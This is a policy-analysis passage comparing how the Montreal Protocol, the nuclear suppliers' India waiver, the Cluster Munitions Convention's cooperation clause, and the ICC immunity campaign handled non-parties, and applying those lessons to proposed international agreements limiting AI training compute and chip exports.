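Barrett himself doubts that the method would work everywhere. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and that trade restrictions might do so. But he warns that restrictions strong enough to work "may lack credibility and legitimacy", and recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024), he and his co-authors similarly propose agreements for single industries that tie a country's obligations to its access to trade.

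### The nuclear rule and the exemption for India

Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment for processing or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The rule applies whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty, so parties may trade with outsiders if the material is safeguarded. The article governs civil nuclear trade, so it does not apply to NATO nuclear sharing.

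On its own, this restriction gave outsiders an advantage. A party without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, whereas a non-party needed them only on what it imported. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, largely closed the gap by agreeing to supply only states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested a nuclear device in 1974, could not meet the new condition without giving up its weapons programme.

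The United States sought to change this for India. Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative* traces the steps from an American law of December 2006 to the IAEA board's approval of a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then met in Vienna and adopted an exemption by consensus on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lets suppliers sell listed nuclear items to India's safeguarded civil programme "notwithstanding" three paragraphs of the group's guidelines. It bases this exemption on India's commitments, including its promises to follow the group's export rules, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for bombs. India did not have to join the Non-Proliferation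 Treaty or meet its central obligation by giving up its weapons, whereas Colombia had to comply with all the ozone controls to qualify for its exception.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) maintained that the exemption violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wording of Article III(2) gives this claim limited support, because the exemption covers only a safeguarded programme. The treaty parties' 1995 agreement gives critics a better argument. It said that new supplies should require safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Imported fuel could also free India's own uranium for bombs.

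The restrictions had failed to bring India into the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed only states that had tested before 1967, so India could have joined only by disarming, and it preferred restricted trade to that. The exemption then removed much of the remaining disadvantage of staying out. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". The suppliers got some restraint from India in return, but they also showed other outsiders that a state may gain access without joining if powerful members value it enough as a partner.

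### What trade restrictions need in order to work

Restricting dealings with outsiders works only if the parties control most of the supply, because otherwise outsiders can buy from one another. The ozone treaty met this condition before it took effect, and the nuclear suppliers' group met it because its 45 members included most of the main exporters. Draft AI agreements that restrict chip exports would likewise depend on their parties controlling most of the chip supply.

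Officials must also be able to trace the item. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but a circuit board cleaned with CFCs may carry no sign of them. Article 4 required parties to study whether they could restrict such products, but did not ban them outright. Chemicals are hard to trace even between parties. Rautenbach and Kumar report that the amounts declared by exporters and importers have long differed because of mixtures, clerical errors and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next. An end-use certificate depends even more on trust, since the buyer's own government issues it.

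Finally, parties must be willing to lose business and strain relations with the states they shut out. The chemical treaty limited both problems by exempting consumer goods and leaving Schedule 3 trade open, but this also reduced the pressure to join. In India's case, keeping the rule would also have meant a quarrel with the United States. WILPF reported that six governments had openly opposed the exemption and that the United States had put strong pressure on them. Because the group decides by consensus, any of the six could have blocked the exemption, but none did.

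## Do cooperation clauses weaken compliance?

Cooperation clauses encourage states to join a treaty by making membership easier, rather than by penalizing states that stay outside it, as trade restrictions do. Critics think these clauses increase membership but weaken compliance. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions leaves the bans on using and owning the weapon in place, and it does not seem to have weakened compliance with them. It has probably made some governments more willing to help an ally that uses cluster munitions. But outsiders can rarely observe such help, and governments disagree about whether the convention forbids it.

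### Four different outcomes

A cooperation clause could change how often parties use the banned weapon, how much they help others use it, how non-parties behave, and how many states join. Only the first two are matters of compliance.

A cooperation clause can affect parties' own use only indirectly. Officers who regularly plan strikes with an ally's cluster munitions might come to see them as ordinary weapons and want them back. There is no evidence that this has happened since 2008. Lithuania wanted cluster munitions, but it had to leave the convention to get them.

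The clause affects help to allies more directly. Britain, Australia and Canada wrote it into their criminal law, so an officer who picks aim points for an ally's cluster munition strike has a defence. A clause can also make it harder for a government to refuse a powerful ally's request for help. If the treaty arguably allows the help, the government has to refuse on policy grounds instead of citing a legal ban. But Article 21(2) also obliges parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions, which gives their officers a reason to object.

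A cooperation clause might lead non-parties to use the banned weapon more, because they would no longer risk losing coalition partners over it. Without a clause, a non-party might leave its cluster munitions at home to keep access to its partners' planners, tankers and bases. Supporters of the clauses expect less use, because clauses attract more members and so more governments can object, some of them from inside the non-party's headquarters. The American record fits either view. The United States almost stopped using antipersonnel mines while it fought beside parties to a treaty without a clause, and it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the concerns of allies whose treaty had one.

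A cooperation clause should make joining more attractive to states with allies outside the treaty, though it could also put off states that want a stricter ban. The evidence from Dublin does not show how many American allies would have refused to join without the clause.

### A good record can mean an easy treaty

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, explain why compliance records can mislead. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise negotiate treaties that are easy to obey. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires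 states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions could improve the compliance record even if parties' conduct stayed the same or got worse. Suppose a British officer helps to plan an American cluster munition strike. If the article is an exception to the ban on assistance, Britain has complied with the convention, though the same act would have been a breach without the article. If the article only clarifies the ban, Britain is in breach either way. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the clause leads parties to give more help than they otherwise would.

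Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more, for a while, by secretly keeping its own. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of a return to high tariffs can deter cheating, but only if the agreed cuts are small enough. A cut of 5% requires a punishment lasting two periods, and even a permanent end to cooperation can support a cut of only about 37%.

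No party would respond to a breach of the cluster munition convention by using cluster bombs itself, so the model does not fit a weapons ban closely. Its general point still applies, because the ban on assistance demands most from states with close allies outside the treaty, and the parties have agreed on no penalty for breaking it. An ally can also punish a state for obeying, as the United States did after New Zealand turned away an American destroyer. One would expect such states either to break a strict ban quietly or to negotiate a weaker one before joining, and Article 21 looks like the result of negotiation.

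Compliance also depends on how easily others can see a violation. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried from 1954 to 1978 to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. Discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors or journalists can find a stockpile of cluster munitions, somewhat as ports could identify a ship without the tanks, but helping to plan a strike is harder to detect, more like discharging oil far out at sea.

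Downs and colleagues even doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol. They cite research, including early work by Barrett, suggesting that the protocol mostly formalized cuts countries were already prepared to make. By the same standard, the cluster munition convention was shallow for the many parties that had never owned the weapon, but deeper for Britain, which still had cluster munitions in service when it agreed to the ban.

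One way to get a deeper treaty is to admit only states that will rarely want to break it. For the cluster munitions treaty, this would have meant a strict ban on assistance and fewer American allies as members. Downs and colleagues say "we do not know" whether states must choose between depth and broad membership.

### Exceptions as insurance

Political scientists who study treaty design tend to view exceptions more favorably. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews their work, much of it by Barbara Koremenos, alongside the legal research. On this view, an exception works like insurance. A government that fears it may not always be able to keep a promise is more likely to make it if the treaty allows some room, and it may accept stricter terms elsewhere. The danger is that governments will later use the exception merely because compliance is inconvenient. Koremenos, Charles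 Lipson and Duncan Snidal warned in 2001 that states may free ride through "self-serving interpretations" of such provisions.

Treaty drafters usually try to prevent this by limiting when a state may use an exception or by attaching duties to its use. A typical escape clause suspends some obligations for a limited time in an emergency, and may require the state to compensate others or explain itself to a monitoring body. Article 21 has none of these safeguards. The permission to cooperate has applied from the start, requires no emergency, and lasts as long as the ally stays outside the convention. A party that relies on it does not have to tell the other parties. It must only notify the ally and discourage use, which outsiders can rarely check. The exception is narrow, however, in that it never covers a party's own use.

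Safeguards can also fall out of use. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade let a country raise trade barriers temporarily if imports seriously injured its producers, and let affected countries retaliate if it offered no compensation. Helfer reports that governments used this provision 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role. Later trade rules relied more on conditions that other countries could challenge before a dispute body. Parties to the cluster munition convention have procedures for raising doubts about one another's conduct, but seem not to have used them over Article 21.

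Who uses an exception also matters. Some human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during an emergency. One study that Helfer summarises, covering 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to do so. Another found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. This is mildly reassuring about Article 21, because the governments that rely on it most openly are Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. But unlike a declared emergency, an exchange officer's work in an American headquarters is hidden from voters and judges.

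Supporters also claim that flexibility prevents withdrawals, which are uncommon but do happen. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of those treaties. A cooperation clause could keep in a treaty a state that would otherwise have to choose between the treaty and a coalition. No party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including Lithuania before it withdrew, is known to have faced that choice.

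### Does arguing about the clause wear down the norm?

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct. Critics of Article 21 worry that it damages the norm against cluster munitions by allowing differing interpretations, discouraging criticism of allies and setting a precedent for further exceptions.

The Cluster Munition Coalition told the parties in 2024 that the convention loses strength and credibility when they do not share an understanding of what it bans. That is plausible. If Canada lets its officers do what New Zealand treats as a crime, an American commander has no reason to think that the stricter view is correct. But Article 21 is not the only source of disagreement. In the same statement, the coalition listed a dispute that has nothing to do with the clause on military cooperation, over investment in companies that make cluster munitions. At least 38 parties and signatories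 consider such investment banned, 11 parties have passed laws against it since 2007, and a few parties hold that the convention allows it. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty also disagreed about the meaning of "assist", though that treaty has no cooperation clause. Much of the disagreement comes from the undefined verb, although Article 21 gave governments a further argument for a loose reading.

The evidence that these clauses mute criticism is better. Objections based on Article 21 weakened the parties' joint condemnations of cluster munitions for several years, although the effect had worn off by 2024.

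The 2017 nuclear weapons ban has no cooperation clause, so the fear of a precedent has not come true so far. This is only weak evidence, because most of the allies that might have asked for a clause stayed away from the negotiations.

*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2018) offers a way to judge how much such disputes matter. Governments may argue about how a norm applies in a particular situation without questioning the norm itself, or they may deny that the norm is valid. Disputes about validity often weaken a norm over time.

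Most of the argument over Article 21 is about how the norm applies. Britain and Canada argue about what their soldiers may do alongside troops from states outside the treaty, but they do not defend cluster munitions as legitimate weapons for their own forces. Lithuania's withdrawal came much closer to challenging the norm's validity, because its government called the weapons critical to deterrence. On this theory, the withdrawal was more dangerous to the norm than the dispute over Article 21, and the clause played no part in Lithuania's decision.

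*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms remain robust under disputes about their application if those disputes do not become permanent. The dispute over Article 21 may not meet this condition, since it began in Dublin in 2008 and was still going in 2026. The book also found that in its contemporary cases, governments went on to attack the norm itself because they saw international institutions as procedurally unfair. The closed drafting of Article 21 caused resentment too, but the governments that complained most about the clause have not attacked the norm itself, because they wanted a stricter ban.

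In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) list contestation as one of several explanations for why norms strengthen or erode, along with power and coercion, stigma, precedent and the degree to which states turn a norm into law. Supporters of the clause can appeal to stigma, since using a weapon that most of NATO has renounced is more embarrassing than using one that only militarily weak states have given up.

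Defenders of cooperation clauses also argue that including one is more honest. Allies will go on fighting beside the United States, and it may be better to state this in a treaty than for each government to adopt its own private definition of assistance. Helfer counts this kind of self-interpretation, along with plain non-compliance, among the informal ways in which states make treaties more flexible. Australia did something similar publicly in its declaration on landmines. The argument would be more convincing if Article 21 had settled what allies may do, but governments still interpret "assist" for themselves, and now they interpret "notwithstanding" as well. The argument applies better to New Zealand's wording, which protects soldiers who merely take part in an operation.

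### When the United States asked for immunity

The International Criminal Court is a rare test case for how parties to a treaty respond when a powerful non-party asks them to make exceptions to it. The court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, entered into force on 1 July 2002, and the United States has not joined.

According to Georgetown Law Library's *International Criminal Court*, Article 98(2) of the statute bars the court from pressing a state to hand over a suspect if the handover would break an international agreement that requires the consent of the "sending State". That phrase usually refers to a country with troops or officials stationed abroad. Starting in 2002, the United States used this provision by asking other governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court without U.S. consent. Like Article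 21, Article 98(2) gave parties a legal argument for accommodating a non-party.

The United States backed its request with a threat to cut military aid. According to Cotton, American law required the government to end this aid to countries that had joined the court, but it exempted NATO members and certain other allies and let the president waive the cut in the national interest. By May 2007, 100 governments had reportedly signed an agreement and 54 had publicly refused. Outside North Africa, 37 of 47 African countries had signed, while Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania held out.

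These totals do not measure how many parties signed, because the United States also approached countries that had never joined the court. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)* confirms that many parties did sign. Whether a signature is a breach depends on how one reads Article 98(2), much as the legality of helping an ally depends on how one reads Article 21.

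Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some states signed and others did not, including the reasons states gave for refusing. American power and the threat of military sanctions explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court. States with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitments. Kelley concludes that international commitments "do not just screen states; they also constrain".

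Screening means that a treaty attracts states that would have behaved well anyway, whereas constraint means that states behave differently because they joined. The distinction matters here because there is good evidence of screening. *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* found that the states most likely to join were democracies with little internal violence, which had the least to fear from prosecution. Non-democracies with weak courts and a history of political violence tended to stay out. Kelley's case partly avoids this problem, because the United States made its request after many states had committed themselves, and their good behaviour at home did not make the request any easier to refuse. However, states that cared most about international law may still have been both more likely to join the court and more likely to resist pressure.

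In *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics* (2010), Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton studied the same campaign and noted that some countries yielded even after ratifying the statute. They found that relative power and dependence on the United States helped explain who agreed, while alliances and security ties mattered less than earlier work had assumed. Ties to other partners could work against an agreement. Romania signed early, but Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003) reported that ratification had apparently stalled in its parliament and that the government wanted to change the agreement to fit European Union principles.

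The case supports two modest conclusions for cluster munitions. Parties can refuse a powerful non-party even when refusing does them some harm, and they are most likely to do so where law matters domestically. The case also suggests that a non-party will use any provision that gives its partners a legal reason to agree.

The comparison is weaker in other ways, most of which are reasons to expect less resistance. Campaigners could count the agreements and governments had to defend them, whereas most military help is secret. NATO members, whose officers are the most likely to work in an American headquarters, were exempt from the cut in aid, so they could refuse without losing it. A government could also take months to consider an agreement about hypothetical prosecutions, while a request for help with an air strike may come when soldiers are under fire.

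### When is a clause worth its cost?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to estimate to settle their argument. Suppose that 8 allies of a non-party would join a treaty without a cooperation clause and 18 would join with one, and that each ally that joins gives up 100 units of banned activity. Suppose also that the clause leads each joiner to help the non-party, which increases the non-party's banned activity by *h* units each time.

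Without the clause, the treaty removes 8 × 100 = 800 units. With it, the treaty removes 18 × (100 − *h*). The clause therefore does more good than harm if

18 × (100 − *h*) > 800

which means that *h* must be below about 56. Each joiner could undo more than half of its own sacrifice before the clause became a bad bargain.

That result looks generous to clauses, but it changes a lot with the assumptions.

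| Assumption | Break-even help per joiner |
|---|---|
| Original example | 56 units |
| The clause attracts 2 extra allies, not 10 | 20 units |
| The 10 extra allies give up only 20 units each | 11 units |
| The 10 extra allies would give the same help if they stayed outside | 125 units |

The third row reflects the point about depth, since states that join only because of a clause may be giving up weapons they hardly used. The last row favours the clause, because an ally outside the treaty has no duty to withhold help. If the ten extra allies would have helped anyway, the clause adds only the help that the other eight now give, and each of them would have to add more than its own 100 units to cancel the gain.

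The calculation also leaves out any effect on the wider norm. If the clause weakened the norm enough for other non-parties to use 180 more units, the break-even point in the original example would fall from 56 to about 46. Help also counts only if it makes a difference. If an American tanker would otherwise have refuelled the aircraft, refuelling by a British tanker adds nothing, though it may still be a breach.

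Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for cluster munitions, and *h* is the hardest to estimate because so much of the help would be secret. But the arithmetic shows that a clause should be compared with a narrower clause as well as with none. Suppose 17 of the 18 allies would accept wording that protected only ordinary joint operations, and that *h* was then 10. The treaty would remove 17 × 90 = 1,530 units, and the broad clause would remove more only if its own *h* were below 15. The Cluster Munition Coalition's last proposal in Dublin was roughly this kind of narrower text.

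### Why comparing treaties cannot settle the question

Comparing treaties that have a cooperation clause with treaties that do not can be misleading, as their membership shows. The cluster munition convention has a clause and 112 parties. The Mine Ban Treaty has no clause and more parties, while the nuclear weapons ban has no clause and 75. A clause therefore seems to deter members if the convention is compared with the Mine Ban Treaty, but to attract them if it is compared with the nuclear weapons ban.

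The treaties differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether cooperation clauses weaken compliance. Landmines were losing their military value for the United States when its allies gave them up, while US nuclear weapons remain central to those allies' defence. The wars also differed. The war in Afghanistan hardly tested the Mine Ban Treaty's ban on assistance, because American forces used almost no antipersonnel mines there.

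The presence of a clause is not random either. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, warns that almost all studies of how treaties influence states face this kind of problem, because governments choose both what a treaty contains and whether to join it, and that the statistical remedies are imperfect. States ask for a cooperation clause when they expect to fight beside a non-party that uses the weapon. Treaties with a clause therefore tend to have more parties with an opportunity to assist a non-party, and researchers might find more assistance among them even if the clause had no effect. The nuclear weapons ban has the opposite bias, because hardly any of its parties have a nuclear-armed ally to assist.

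Simmons also points out that states that never ratify a treaty may still absorb its norms, which weakens comparisons of parties with non-parties. If the cluster munition convention made the United States more reluctant to use the weapon, such a comparison would understate the convention's effect.

A better test would compare officers within a single coalition. Canadian, British, New Zealand and Norwegian officers may serve in the same headquarters, under the same convention but different national laws. If the New Zealanders and Norwegians regularly stepped aside from planning cluster munition strikes and the others did not, that would be fair evidence that permissive laws lead officers to help more with such strikes. If the non-party ally then chose another weapon more often when officers under the stricter laws were on duty, that would also be evidence that their refusal changed its behaviour.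 Only the governments hold the records needed for this test.

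## What do proposed AI agreements say about countries that stay outside?

No treaty limiting the computing power used for AI is in force, so provisions on outsiders exist only in proposals. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would deny outsiders AI chips, forbid parties to help with banned research, and let parties use force against dangerous projects in any country. It has no clause permitting parties to cooperate with non-parties that exceed its limits.

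### What the draft would limit

The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

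These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

Parties would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so reaching the lower threshold takes

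10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, roughly two years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one.

A non-party with 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at the same price, could complete a run of the banned size in a week. The agreement would not bind it, so the parties could only try to deny it the chips or stop it by other means.

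### Who may buy chips, and who may rent them

Article VI of the draft controls the supply of chips. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would make some of the decisions, and a technical body overseen by the council would make others.

| Item | Sale between parties | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
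| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Unrestricted under this article | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rules are stricter on equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. Without the stricter rules, a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The last row applies to much more than AI, because the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced.

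Taiwan is the hardest case for these rules because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, but China's role as a founding party would make it difficult for Taiwan to join. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft does not provide for this. Article I allows only parties to own potentially dangerous chips and chip factories, and a presumption of denial would apply to the equipment that TSMC needs. Negotiators would have to add an exception like the Montreal Protocol's for non-parties that follow its rules.

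Scher and colleagues treat renting chips more leniently than buying them. Article VI covers sales and transfers, but they accept in their notes that customers in non-party states could still use chips in party states through cloud services. Monitors would check that nobody used the chips for a banned training run. They also mention stricter options in the notes, such as barring outsiders from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet.

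This choice fits awkwardly with Article I, which allows only parties to "own or operate" the relevant chips and denies non-parties "such access". A company that rents a cluster and runs its own software on it arguably operates it. The reporting duty in Article IV is also unclear. It covers training runs by a party or by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes the owner of a data centre but perhaps not a foreign customer. These are probably drafting problems, since the draft requires the chips to be monitored no matter who uses them.

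The parties have good reason to allow rentals, because an outsider that can rent chips has less need to build its own chip industry, and the parties can see what it is doing. But the outsider also gets much of the benefit of membership without joining. It still doesn't possess the chips, which matters most to a government that fears being cut off.

### Helping an outsider

Under Article VIII(4) of the draft, parties must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". This includes funding, hosting, supervising, or teaching such research, publishing it, and providing controlled tools or chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to prevent the part of the work done in its country.

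The list leaves less uncertainty than the word "assist" does in the cluster munition convention. A government whose university hosted a banned project could not plausibly deny that hosting it was assistance. But the ban covers only research that the technical body has classed as prohibited, which would mainly be work on better training methods, chip design and chip manufacture.

The draft is less clear about help that is not research. Engineers from a party might help a non-party ally carry out a 10^25 FLOP training run using well-known methods. Article VI would stop their government from supplying the chips, but Article VIII would be hard to apply to the engineers. Other parties would have to rely on the general promise in Article I not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (superintelligence). That promise probably covers the engineers' work, though a government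 that wanted to help its ally could dispute that.

The draft also requires each party to stop prohibited research by entities "within its jurisdiction", but it does not expressly require criminal laws like Britain's cluster munitions law, which applies to citizens abroad. In a later post on non-parties, however, MIRI describes the assistance ban as applying to people and organisations wherever they go, so a researcher who moved to a non-party to do banned work would risk arrest.

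The draft also does not expressly ban a party from using a powerful model that a non-party has trained. It bans the deployment of superintelligence, but its other limits apply to training, research and chips. A party's armed forces could apparently run a non-party ally's model on monitored chips, even if the ally had used far more than 10^24 FLOP to train it, as long as the model was not superintelligent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training, and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

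The draft goes further in one respect than any assistance ban in the weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" too weak for superintelligence, because a single success anywhere could be fatal. The draft's Article I therefore requires each party to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties against superintelligence development in non-party states. A party can comply just by not impeding those measures. MIRI confirms that parties would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. Article X encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous projects abroad.

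### Force against outsiders, including allies

Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, the party must first use measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. After that, the party may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize chips or attack facilities. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must stop when the threat ends.

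If a party takes action under Article XII, the other parties promise not to treat it as aggression or retaliate. For a state with an ally outside the agreement, this is close to the opposite of a cooperation clause. If one party bombed a non-party's data centre as Article XII allows, another party that had promised to defend that country would have to choose between its alliance and the agreement, because no article protects existing defence commitments.

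The parties' consent would not make an attack on a non-party lawful, because the non-party would keep its rights under the United Nations Charter. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. That is a weak basis, because Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not obviously an armed attack.

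Parties that leave would face the same threat as countries that stay outside. They would have to give a year's notice and use that time to hand over or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Lithuania faced nothing comparable when it left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### How outsiders could strain the agreement

In a later post, MIRI answers the objection that a halt is pointless if some countries carry on. It accepts that one reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint, and describes several ways outsiders could do damage without building superintelligence themselves.

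Parties might cheat by secretly moving research to unmonitored sites in countries outside the agreement. Researchers might also move to these countries, and even a few could matter because few people can advance the most capable models. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the cost of compliance and could undercut those inside, so companies would lobby their governments not to join. Members also have to monitor every outsider, and each member's share of the cost is highest when the agreement has few members.

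Continued research is the most serious of these problems, because it could make the thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the number of years *n* before 10^22 FLOP achieves what once took 10^24 is given by

3^*n* = 100, so *n* ≈ 4.2

After a little over four years, a week of training on 16 H100s would produce a model that the agreement had originally banned. But that estimate reflects research by the whole field, and a few outside countries with little hardware would advance more slowly. MIRI thinks such a country would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage in chips. A country that already had many chips and researchers might need much less time, which helps explain why the post considers it vital for all such countries to join.

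The post proposes bringing outsiders in through rewards and penalties rather than concessions. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help and money toward their costs. Non-members would lose access to chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could also face import bans on their AI services. MIRI concludes that partial membership is "not a deal-breaker".

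That conclusion depends heavily on who the first members are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The plan is much more convincing if both countries join, since few others could replace the chips the two withheld.

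Smaller countries might still hesitate to join because of how the agreement would be run. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a 15-member council with ten elected seats, and a conference in which every party had a vote. In the November 2025 draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. A government would have to weigh its access to chips against rules that the United States and China could change by themselves.

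### Starting without the superpowers

Most plans begin with the two leading countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as part of a deal between all major powers. A proposal from late 2025 is instead about what middle powers could do if neither superpower joined at first.

The proposed agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would grow as an outsider crossed agreed red lines, from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. Members would act together so that any retaliation fell on all of them. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, on the theory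 that very dangerous AI research amounts to an armed attack.

The proposal relies on the same mechanism as the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined, whereas a coalition with 20% of the world economy would at first do most of its trade with outsiders. Its strength would depend less on its size than on which countries it included. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. A coalition that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could put real pressure on both superpowers, while a larger one without them might have little to withhold.

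Many middle powers also depend on the United States for their defence. If the United States stayed outside the agreement and crossed the red lines, they would have to impose sanctions on the country that defends them. In Dublin, American allies asked for a cooperation clause to avoid a much smaller conflict of loyalties.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but requires parties to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it, for civilian and military purposes. A party's army could not use an ally's model above the limit, though the MIRI draft apparently allows this. Miotti's treaty does not ban assisting others, restrict chip sales to non-parties or regulate cooperation with them. It requires parties to report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and leaves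 most of the enforcement to an agency that the parties would negotiate later.

In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify whole countries, rather than companies, for meeting standards on civilian AI. Participating states could then ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of specialised chips to them, so an outsider's treatment would depend on whether it met the standards.

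### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have spent years discussing one military use of AI, weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the earlier talks on cluster munitions failed. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

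The experts' drafts were provisional. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does. A draft from July 2026 contained four paragraphs of prohibitions, and the ICRC (2026) singled out the one on using the weapons as particularly important. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the final report in September did not fully reflect the group's progress but was sufficient to start negotiating a treaty.

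The review conference in November 2026 did not start those negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed during the last night. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports the same failure to agree on a mandate.

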